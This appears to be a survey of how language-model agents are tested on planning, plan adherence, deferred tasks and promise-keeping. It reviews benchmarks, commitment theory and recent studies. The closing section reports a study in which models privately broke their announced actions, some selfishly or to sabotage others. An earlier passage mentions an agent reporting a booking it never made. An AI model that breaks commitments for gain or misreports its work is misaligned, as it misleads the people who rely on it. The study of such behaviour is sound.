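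As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first ability is judging which actions the rules allow and what happens next. The second is judging which states an agent could ever reach and what every successful plan must include. The formula multiplies the chances of success on the two parts of a question, so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 30% chance on the second has a 27% chance of answering correctly.

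Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. If this holds more widely, models could stop making illegal moves long before they learn to recognise impossible tasks. But the evidence for two abilities is fairly modest. A statistical model that assumed two abilities correctly predicted 86.1% of unseen answers, compared with 84.7% for one that assumed a single ability. The largest language model in the study had 27 billion parameters. The most capable models probably have far more and may behave differently.

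### From PlanBench to recent models

Researchers began testing language models on formal planning because answers to everyday planning questions were hard to interpret. A model that gives sensible steps for cooking dinner might be planning, or it might be repeating a recipe. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from tasks that planning researchers already used, mainly stacking blocks and delivering packages. It tests eight abilities, including writing a plan, predicting the effects of a plan, and replanning after an unexpected change. Some versions replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, so that a model has to rely on the rules.

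In one example, a red block is on a blue block, a yellow block is on an orange block, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, needlessly moved the red block there too, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. The plan is valid but takes six steps when four would be enough, so its efficiency is 4/6, or 67%. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 and an earlier model fell well short on many of the abilities, including plan writing.

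PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains from an international planning competition. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with VAL. For comparison, they ran planning programs, which search for a plan using the formal rules. They later added models from 2026.

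| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planning programs did not hold for every type of task. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with 31 for the best program, but only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 34 for the best program. It also used far more computing power than the programs, which each had one processor core and 30 minutes per task.

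Gemini's success with random names is good evidence that it did more than recall familiar solutions. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so familiarity may still have helped with those. In the four domains it never identified, the number of tasks it solved fell only from 141 to 134.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of tasks in each of four PlanBench domains. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49% when it wrote the plans itself, but 90% to 100% when it translated the tasks into PDDL and a planning program solved them. The low scores may understate GPT-5.4's planning ability, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% without a planning program. Differences in the models' settings, such as how much reasoning each one did, might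 explain this. A language model also graded the answers against reference plans, and it may have rejected valid plans that differed from them.

Success in these domains does not carry over to every kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles in topology, which concerns how things connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning puzzles, the best result of any model on the full set. On the easiest level, it scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%.

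These results do not show whether newer models have overcome the other weaknesses of GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Corrêa and colleagues asked for complete plans, so their test does not compare planning in advance with planning while acting. They also counted only valid plans, so a model gets no credit for recognising an impossible task.

### Planning on live websites

Real websites have no formal list of rules. Pages change, menus fail to respond, and an agent often has to act to find out what its options are. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) therefore uses language models to judge the runs and divides each task into three stages that can be tested separately. In high-level planning, the agent breaks the task into subgoals, such as "filter by price". In execution, it turns each subgoal into clicks and typing. In replanning, it revises the plan after a subgoal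 fails.

The researchers tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models that now have successors, on 104 tasks. To separate planning from execution, they gave the agents plans based on the steps human experts had marked as essential. Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

In one run, for example, GPT-5 nano made its own reasonable plan but failed to carry it out. The agent had to find deals for an amusement park called Great Escape on a company's website. It planned to open the deals section, select the park and read the deals. It tried three times to select the park from a menu, but failed each time and never reached the deals. Across all its runs, 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open did not work.

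Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. This is plausible for these models, but they count some planning as execution. The human plans averaged only three subgoals, and the agents took about seven actions to carry them out, so the agents still had to plan on a smaller scale by choosing those actions and their order.

The agents could revise their plan once after a failure. This raised GPT-5 nano's success rate substantially, even though its new plans matched the human ones less closely. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 61% to 56%. An agent that has explored a website may have learned that the obvious route doesn't work, so similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a plan's quality. This comparison also doesn't measure whether an agent follows the plan it has written.

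GPT-5 nano judged whether each subgoal and task was complete, including in its own runs, which adds uncertainty to the results. The researchers checked 50 decisions of each kind and agreed with 82% of those about subgoals and 86% of those about tasks. If GPT-5 nano was as likely to misjudge a completed task as a failed one, a measured success rate of 36.4% would mean a true rate of about 31%. If its errors about subgoals were independent, the chance of judging all the subgoals in a three-subgoal plan correctly would be 0.82³, or about 55%.

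Aghzal and colleagues also asked for some plans in PDDL, and these were shorter and closer to the human plans. But the checking was still inexact, because the model itself wrote the rules for each action and nothing guaranteed that those rules matched the website's behavior.

### Exact checking or realistic tasks

Exact checking is better for finding out whether a model can plan at all. It catches an illegal step that a check of the final state would miss, and it can prove that a task is impossible. On a live website, a tester can rarely be certain that a task is impossible. If an agent reports that no trip to Copenhagen costs less than €800, there may still be a cheap room on a site that nobody searched.

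Realistic tests reveal problems that simplified environments leave out. Sun and colleagues, for example, added irrelevant tools to some of their tasks, much as a company's software might offer an agent dozens of functions it doesn't need. With these tools added, GPT-5's success rate fell from 77% to 55% when it had to write a complete plan, and from 85% to 79% when it only had to choose the next few actions.

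Small differences in the set-up can also reverse a finding. In the formal worlds, every model did worse when it acted step by step, but all 12 models in Sun and colleagues' study did better when choosing the next few actions than when writing a complete plan. GPT-4o's rate was 58% for the next actions and 20% for complete plans. The results are compatible because Sun and colleagues gave the models a record of earlier steps, so a model's own mistakes could not carry over into its answer, whereas the agent in the formal worlds had to get every step right. An agent with a 95% chance of choosing each action correctly would complete a ten-step plan only about 60% of the time.

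Even an exact check can pass a badly planned run. The lucky agent in the Copenhagen example took only legal actions and met the goal, so a formal check of that run would call its plan valid. To detect the luck, a tester has to average over the situations the agent might have faced:

chance that the plan works = sum over starting states s of p(s) × valid(plan, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of starting state s, given what the agent could have known, and valid(plan, s) is 1 if the plan works from s and 0 otherwise.

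A simulated booking site could offer much of the realism of a live website's pages and tools and still allow this calculation. The tester would control the prices, write down the rules for payments and refunds, and hide some facts until the agent looked them up. A program could then check every action, and the tester could rerun the task with different prices. Building such a site takes more work than using a live one, and it can include only the complications its designers thought of.

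## Testing whether an agent keeps to its own plan

An agent can write a valid plan and then do something else. That may be a mistake, or it may be the right response to a change such as a cancelled flight, so a test of commitment needs a rule for when an agent should keep or drop its plan. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on such rules in the 1980s and 1990s.

### What commitment to a plan means

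The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. A traveller may want to visit both Copenhagen and Rome, but intending to visit Copenhagen settles where she will go. She then works out how to get there, rejects plans that conflict with the trip, and tries again if her first attempt to book a flight fails. *Proactive AI* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, describes Bratman's plans as partial commitments that save an agent from deciding everything afresh at every moment.

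In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) define commitment precisely by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. An agent with a persistent goal keeps it until the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. In a weaker form of commitment, the agent may also drop the goal when the reason for it disappears. For example, an agent booking a trip may stop if the customer no longer wants to travel.

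These conditions refer to what the agent believes. If a website wrongly shows every flight as full, an agent that gives up has not broken its commitment, though it may have trusted one website too easily. A tester therefore has to judge the decision to give up by the information the agent had.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three strategies within belief-desire-intention theory. In the table, φ is the outcome the agent intends, such as having a flight to Copenhagen.

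| Strategy | The agent intends φ until | Every flight sells out | The customer calls off the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes φ | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | Stops | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops when the flights sell out because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve.

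Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent cannot hold an intention forever. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. If it intends to book a flight and no flight exists, that belief will be false. A tester who sees an agent report a booking it never made should therefore consider whether its instructions allowed it to stop for any other reason.

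An agent can also use one strategy for its goal and another for the steps towards it. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent would abandon the trip if the customer cancelled, but once it had chosen the €310 flight, it would not consider another while that one was still available.

Many current agents keep a to-do list. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a task on that list is a commitment in this sense only if the software also records why the task is still active and which events would allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. Without that record, a tester can see that a task has disappeared from the list but cannot tell whether the agent had good reason to remove it.

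Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check whether to do so. Checking takes time, and the world may change while the agent is thinking.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* presented a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the world to test whether the best way of reasoning depends on the surroundings. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version in which holes appear on a grid and the agent earns points by reaching them before they vanish.

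One study compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still sound. In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents did better if planning was quick, because they noticed when a goal had disappeared and could pursue another. Slower planning favoured the bold agents.

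A simplified calculation shows how the two factors interact. Suppose every target is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes p units. A target survives each unit of time with probability s. The bold agent plans once and walks all ten steps without looking. The cautious agent plans before every step and turns to a new target as soon as it sees that the old one has gone. The numbers of targets they reach per unit of time are

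bold: s^(10 + p) / (10 + p)

cautious: s^(10(1 + p)) / [(1 + p) × (1 + s^(1 + p) + s^(2(1 + p)) + … + s^(9(1 + p)))]

The long denominator is the average time the cautious agent spends on a target, including targets it gives up on. The table shows the targets reached per 100 units of time.

| Chance that a target vanishes, per unit of time | Planning time | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
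| 1% | 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each agent behaves the same way in every row, but the better choice changes. A measure of how often an agent kept its plan therefore cannot be interpreted unless the tester also states how fast the relevant facts change and how much effort reconsidering takes.

Most tests of language-model agents use environments that pause while the model thinks, so an agent that replans spends money but misses no opportunities. Even there, an agent may lack information when it makes its plan. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, all weaker than the best current models. In one set of 100 tasks, an agent had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. Aggressive agents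 guessed the missing connections and planned the whole route, while conservative agents planned only as far as they had seen.

The two approaches solved a similar share of tasks, but the aggressive agents tried many more impossible moves. With statistics on where the rooms usually lay, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones. Without the statistics, they saved few calls. Only the aggressive agents received the statistics, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of committing to a long plan. Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when the agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo. By that advice, an agent could guess when navigating a website's menus but should not guess when buying a non-refundable ticket.

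### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents planned with what they did. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, three open models well behind the strongest current ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

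Each model worked under three conditions. In one, it chose its actions one at a time without an explicit plan. In another, it wrote a plan, which the harness placed in its instructions before letting it act in the same step-by-step way. In the remaining condition, the model chose one of four planning modes, and the harness ran a program built to enforce that mode:

- **Predefined:** the agent follows a fixed list of steps.
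- **Sequential:** the agent carries out one step at a time and may revise the rest of the plan.
- **Hierarchical:** the agent divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers.
- **Search:** the agent writes up to four alternative plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run.

Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check whether agents followed a plan that was only in their instructions. It matches each planned step to the agent's actions. A run preserves the plan only if every step the program can check has a match, in the planned order. Extra actions in between are allowed. These are the percentages of runs that preserved the plan.

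| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper is not fully consistent about these numbers. Its text gives 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. It also gives 66% to 69% for WebArena, which does not match the results table. In both sets of figures, agents preserved their plans more often on WebArena than on the other benchmarks.

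The models were less likely to preserve longer plans. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some of this decline follows from the all-or-nothing rule. If an agent follows each step with probability r, independently of the others, it preserves a plan of k steps with probability r^k. DeepSeek's 36.7% for four or five steps corresponds to r ≈ 0.80, which predicts about 24% for six or seven steps. The measured figure was 21.4%, so DeepSeek may have been nearly as reliable on each step of the longer plans. The same calculation predicts 36% for Gemma, but it preserved only 4.8%. Gemma's hierarchical plans averaged ten steps and its sequential ones about four, so the type of plan may explain part of its steeper decline.

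### Did following the plan help?

Oota and colleagues conclude that enforcing a plan's structure substantially improves task success. DeepSeek's success rates show that the benefit depends heavily on what the harness enforces.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the instructions | Fixed plan, enforced | Mode chosen by the model, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
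| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |

The enforced fixed plan is the closest test of whether sticking to a plan helps, because the other modes add revision, extra workers or several attempts. Compared with putting the plan in the instructions, enforcing it had effects on DeepSeek that ranged from a gain of 8 points on ALFWorld to a loss of 10 on WebArena. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, rising from 15.3% to 51.5%. Strict adherence may help a model that easily drifts off task but hinder one that adapts well to new information.

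Search scored 91.8% on ALFWorld, and only a small part of the gain came from making repeated attempts. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek three times without a plan and had the same judge choose the best run. This scored 52.6%. But search needs a fresh start after each attempt, which an agent cannot get once it has paid for a non-refundable flight.

Agents did not need to complete every planned step to succeed either. With the hierarchical mode enforced on ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed its whole plan in only 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%, so many of the planned steps must have been unnecessary. A language model's ratings of the written plans also had almost no correlation with success.

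### When departing from a plan is a mistake

The order check cannot distinguish a broken commitment from a sensible revision. In most ALFWorld runs, DeepSeek chose a sequential plan, which by definition lets the agent change later steps in response to what it finds. But the check compares the agent's actions with the original list, so an agent that revises a sequential plan for good reason can fail the check even though it is doing what it said it would do.

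In one published run, the agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then look for a second one. It found both pillows on the same armchair, so it did not need another search. A test that counted the skipped search as a failure would penalise the agent for remembering what it had seen.

People find these cases hard to judge too. Two people independently assessed 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's κ was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages of preserved plans are therefore rough estimates, and they are better evidence that agents often depart from their plans than of how often they are wrong to do so.

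A graded score at least separates small departures from large ones. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by coding agents that had instructions to read the code, reproduce the bug, repair it and check the repair. Their score is

compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × phases within the plan)^(1/3)

Each factor is a fraction from 0 to 1. An agent that reproduces the bug before reading the code scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91. One that neither reproduces the bug nor checks the repair scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. Both runs would fail equally under an all-or-nothing rule.

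The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, and much stronger models have since overtaken all four. Runs that followed the plan more closely tended to succeed more often, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures and raised the success rate. This suggests that some departures happened because the plan had lost its influence as the conversation grew, not because the agent had found a reason to change it. The plan came from the agents' instructions, so the study is weaker evidence about commitment to a plan that an agent has made itself, but testers can use the same method to study that. If an agent returns to its own plan after being shown it again, it probably had no good reason to depart from it.

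A good reason to change a plan is new information that makes keeping the plan worse than changing it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, turns this into a calculation with three options: repair the damaged part, make a new plan, or give up and do something else, such as hand the task to a person. The theory includes a price for each change, because other people may have arranged their own affairs around the plan. Repair is better than a new plan when

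Δ + c_R + σ·m_R < c_P + σ·m_P

Here Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new plan, c_R and c_P are the effort needed to work out the repair and the new plan, m_R and m_P are the numbers of actions each would change, and σ is the penalty per change.

Suppose an airline cancels one flight in a group trip with ten bookings. A repair costs €1 to work out, changes two bookings and leaves a trip that is €30 worse than the best alternative. A new plan costs €2 to work out and changes seven bookings. If each changed booking causes the travellers σ euros' worth of trouble, repair is better when 31 + 2σ < 2 + 7σ, or when σ is more than €5.80. If handing the task to a person is worth more than either repair or a new plan, the agent should hand it over.

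Tewari concludes from this that if making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep an old one is that someone else relies on it. Commitment to its own plan would then be unimportant for an agent that replans easily and works alone. However, in Tewari's model a new plan is always the best one available, and language models often plan badly. An agent that replans after every small surprise has many chances to introduce an error, such as forgetting a room it has already paid for. Tewari checked the mathematics with simulations but did not test the theory on working agents.

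The theory also helps testers decide where to place a disruption. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, breaking a randomly chosen step affects 5.5 steps on average, including the broken one, compared with one step if the steps are independent. Two tests that each cancel one booking can therefore require the agent to change very different amounts of its plan.

### Two scenarios that differ in one number

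A tester can tell stubbornness from good judgement by running two versions of a task that differ only in one fact, which determines whether the agent should change its plan.

Suppose a customer wants the cheapest trip that reaches Copenhagen by 18:00 on Friday and costs at most €800. The customer cannot answer questions and has authorised the agent to choose. A €310 flight arrives at 14:00, a €345 flight arrives at 16:00, and the only suitable room costs €450. The agent can look all this up before buying anything and must record its plan. The right plan is the €310 flight and the room, for €760.

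When the agent opens the payment page for the €310 flight, it sees a notice of a delay with an offer of the €345 flight instead. The wording is the same in both versions, except for the length of the delay.

| | Reason to keep the plan | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| New arrival time | 15:00 | 19:00 |
| To pass, the agent must end with | The €310 flight and the €450 room | The €345 flight and the €450 room |
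| Total cost | €760 | €795 |
| Typical failure | Paying €35 more for no benefit | Buying a flight that arrives too late |

In both versions, the agent may look at the other flight, recalculate the total or rewrite its plan before it pays. It fails if it cancels the trip or books anything else. When the delay is five hours, it should replace the flight but keep the same room, because nothing about the room has changed.

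Runs in which the agent planned a different trip from the start are failures of planning, so the tester should exclude them and report how many there were. An agent that reaches the notice with the right plan has so far had all the information it needed, unlike GPT-6 Astra on the cone course, which settled on its route too early.

Suppose an agent switches flights in 18 of 20 runs with the long delay and in 4 of 20 with the short one. Its commitment score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.22, and would fall to about ±0.07 with 200 runs of each version and the same rates.

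Running the task with other delays shows how long a delay has to be before an agent switches flights. The €310 flight still arrives in time with a delay of up to four hours, so a good agent should keep it if the delay is three hours and switch if it is five. An agent that usually switches at a two-hour delay gives up its plan too easily, and one that waits until the delay reaches six hours keeps to it too long. The tester should repeat the test with other tasks and wording, or the result may reflect how the agent responds to one particular notice.

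The notice tells the agent that something has changed, so these runs do not show how often it would check unprompted. To measure that, the tester can remove the notice and put the delay on a separate status page that costs the agent €1 to open. If arriving late costs the customer €200 and 2% of flights have serious delays, a check saves €4 on average, which is more than the fee, so the agent should check before it buys the ticket. If only 0.1% of flights have serious delays, the average saving is €0.20, which is less than the fee, so the agent should buy without checking. Because the right choice depends on the delay rate, the tester has to give the agent that rate in each case.

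## Testing whether an agent keeps promises and remembers deferred tasks

An agent may drop its own plan whenever it has a good reason. A promise is harder to drop, because someone else relies on it and usually only that person can release the agent from it. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call such a promise a social commitment.

### The parts and life of a promise

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gave an early formal account of social commitments and of the operations that agents can perform on them. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) writes a commitment with four parts:

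C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a result if a condition comes true. Suppose an agent tells a manager, "I'll send you the sales report within an hour of the data arriving." The agent is the debtor, the manager is the creditor, the arrival of the data is the condition, and a report within the hour is the result. Testing requires the deadline because without one, a missing report might still arrive, and a tester could never conclude that the agent had broken its promise.

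| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor takes on the obligation | The agent sends its message at 9:00 |
| Due | The condition comes true | The data arrive at 14:00 |
| Fulfilled | The debtor delivers the result | The manager has the report by 15:00 |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | At 11:00, the agent writes that it can't produce the report |
| Released | The creditor lets the debtor off | The manager writes that the report is no longer necessary |
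| Violated | The deadline passes without any of these endings | At 15:00, the manager has heard nothing |

If the data never arrive, the agent has no obligation. Cancelling is less clear-cut, since the manager would have time to find another source after a warning at 11:00 but not after one at 14:59.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar life cycle for language-model agents that delegate work to one another. There, an agent has no duty to do requested work until it accepts the request. An agent that never answers the manager's request therefore hasn't broken a promise, though it may be a poor assistant.

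Singh later noted that social commitments are quite different from what older work in AI and philosophy called commitments. Social commitments are easier to test because, as *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains, an observer who can read the messages can verify whether an agent made a promise and kept it, whereas verifying an intention requires knowing the agent's inner workings. A tester therefore doesn't have to ask the agent to write down its plan.

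### Three reasons for a missing report

If an agent promises a report by 15:00 and doesn't deliver it, it may have forgotten, been unable to write it, or chosen to do something else. The outcome is the same in all three cases, so a tester needs a separate test for each cause.

| Cause | Test | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Fill the hours before 14:00 with other work. Run the task with and without a reminder when the data arrive | Send the report without the reminder |
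| Being unable | Make the data file unreadable | Tell the manager in time |
| Choosing not to | Give the reminder, confirm that the agent can write the report, and offer it something more rewarding to do at 14:00 | Send the report anyway |

Suppose an agent sends a promised report on time in 60 of 100 runs without a reminder and in 90 of 100 with one. Forgetting then explains about 30 of the 40 failures without a reminder. If the agent is still reminded but also has a tempting alternative, and it now sends the report on time in only 70 of 100 runs, it gives up about 20 promises in 100 because it prefers the alternative.

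Inability has had the least attention of the three. Nguyen and colleagues measure the share of tool errors that an agent reports, which is close to what such a test needs, but they don't measure whether the report comes early enough to be useful. They also average this share with three other measures, including task completion, so an agent that finishes most of its work can score well even if it hides its failures.

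A tester may also want to know when an agent gave up. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* proposes watching the actions of the agent that made the promise for signs that it is no longer working towards the promised result. This suits continuous jobs better than deferred ones, because an agent that answers emails while it waits for data is making no progress on the report it promised but hasn't abandoned it.

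### Remembering to act later

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, with a simulated week adapted from a board-game-like test for people. At each of the week's 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, picks one of three everyday activities to continue the day, and decides whether any deferred task is due.

Some tasks are due at a certain time and others after an event, such as an appointment slot opening. The agent chooses its actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. It can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them. Eleven updates cancel, replace or reschedule tasks during the week. In total, 81 tasks count towards the score.

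The main score is called F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tasks the agent does at the right step, FP is the number of actions it takes that are not due at that step, and FN is the number of due tasks it leaves undone at that step. The score penalises both forgotten tasks and wrong actions. An agent that does 41 of the 81 tasks on time and nothing else scores 67%, as does an agent that completes all 81 on time but also takes 81 wrong actions. These failures would affect users very differently, especially if the tasks involved medication.

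Liu and Gabriel also report more specific errors. A miss is a task that the agent hasn't done by the end of the day. An action is late if it comes one step late for an event, or up to an hour late for a set time. A false alarm is an action that isn't due, or one that comes after the period that counts as late. The F1 formula counts a late action both as a due task left undone and as a wrong action, so doing a task late lowers the score more than never doing it. For most promises, lateness should lower the score less, since the manager would rather have the report at 15:20 than not at all.

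The study tested eight models in eight configurations: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. Much stronger models have appeared since.

| Configuration | Average F1 | Wrong actions, all models | Checks of hidden sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Prompts to check, if the agent switches them on | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
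| Prompts to check every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Prompts to check every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Three helpers, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 1,661 |
| Three helpers, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 1,661 |

The best result, 65.1%, is an average over the eight models, although the paper's abstract presents it as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration, the highest score of any single run. The two voting configurations reuse the helpers' earlier proposals, so they are not new runs.

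Small differences in the table are unreliable because each model attempted the same week only once in each configuration. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 42.0% to 71.9% when it could switch on the prompts, well above both larger Qwen3 models, but this may be partly luck. The result with helper agents is harder to attribute to luck. The helpers made 1,661 checks and gathered far more information than any single agent, but the coordinator made worse decisions with it.

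Many of the failures occurred because the agent didn't notice that it was time to act, which can happen even when it remembers its promise. In the best configuration, agents did 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required checking another hidden source. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked for an update from the library.

The menu also makes remembering easier than it would be in real work, where an agent that has promised a report gets no list of tasks. Because the menu shows entries such as "Take antibiotic at breakfast", the agent only has to recognise a task.

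Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a memory system that keeps a list of pending intentions and decides separately whether it is time to act on each. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on PM-Bench from 52% to 76%. The number of tasks completed on time rose from 35 to 57, and false alarms fell from 18 to 8. Sonnet 4.5 also received guidance based on the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which an agent in real use might not get. But GPT-4o improved from 48% to 70% without that guidance, so feedback can't explain the whole effect.

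Storing pending intentions seems to have mattered less than judging when to act on them. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at each new event, Sonnet 4.5's score fell by only about two points. In a task to phone an insurance desk, two other memory systems proposed the call too early because a related event had prompted them to recall it. One of them proposed the call again after the user had cancelled it. A test of promises should therefore include some that the recipient cancels, to check that the agent drops them.

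### Breaking a promise for gain

To find out whether an agent chooses to break a promise, a tester has to make breaking it worthwhile and rule out forgetting. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with six games from economics. The model's instructions contain the rules, the action it has publicly announced and what the other players have announced, so it doesn't have to remember its promise. It then chooses its real action in private.

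In the fishing game, for example, each of three players can catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Shi and colleagues sort deviations from the announced action by how they affect the player and the group.

| Type | Player | Group | Example with three players | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | All announce that they will catch nothing. The player catches five, and the lake survives | 72.9% |
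| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | The player announces a payment of five tokens into a shared pool and pays nothing | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | The announced catches are two, four and four. The player who announced two catches nothing, which saves the lake | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | One player announces a visit to a bar that two people would overcrowd. Another, who announced staying home, goes too | 19.3% |

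The label "win-win" is generous. In the fishing example, only the player who broke the announcement gains anything.

Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average deviation rate was 56.6%. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. All nine models now have stronger successors.

The meaning of the 56.6% figure depends on how the study counts scenarios. A scenario combines the player's own announcement with a summary of the others'. The fishing game with three players has 66 scenarios, because the player can make six announcements and the other two players' announcements can add up to eleven totals. The researchers asked each model five times per scenario and counted its most common answer. They used groups of three, four and five players and gave every game equal weight, so a game with six scenarios counted as much as one with 66. The paper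 gives both 756 and 1,347 as the number of scenarios per model, but only 756 fits this way of counting.

Now consider a player that ignores its own announcement and simply picks the best action. In the three games with two options, its choice differs from the announcement half the time. In the three games with six options, it differs five times out of six. Its deviation rate is

(3 × 50% + 3 × 83.3%) / 6 = 66.7%

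GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%. The average of 56.6% therefore suggests that most models gave their announcements little weight, but it doesn't mean they would break more than half of their promises in ordinary work.

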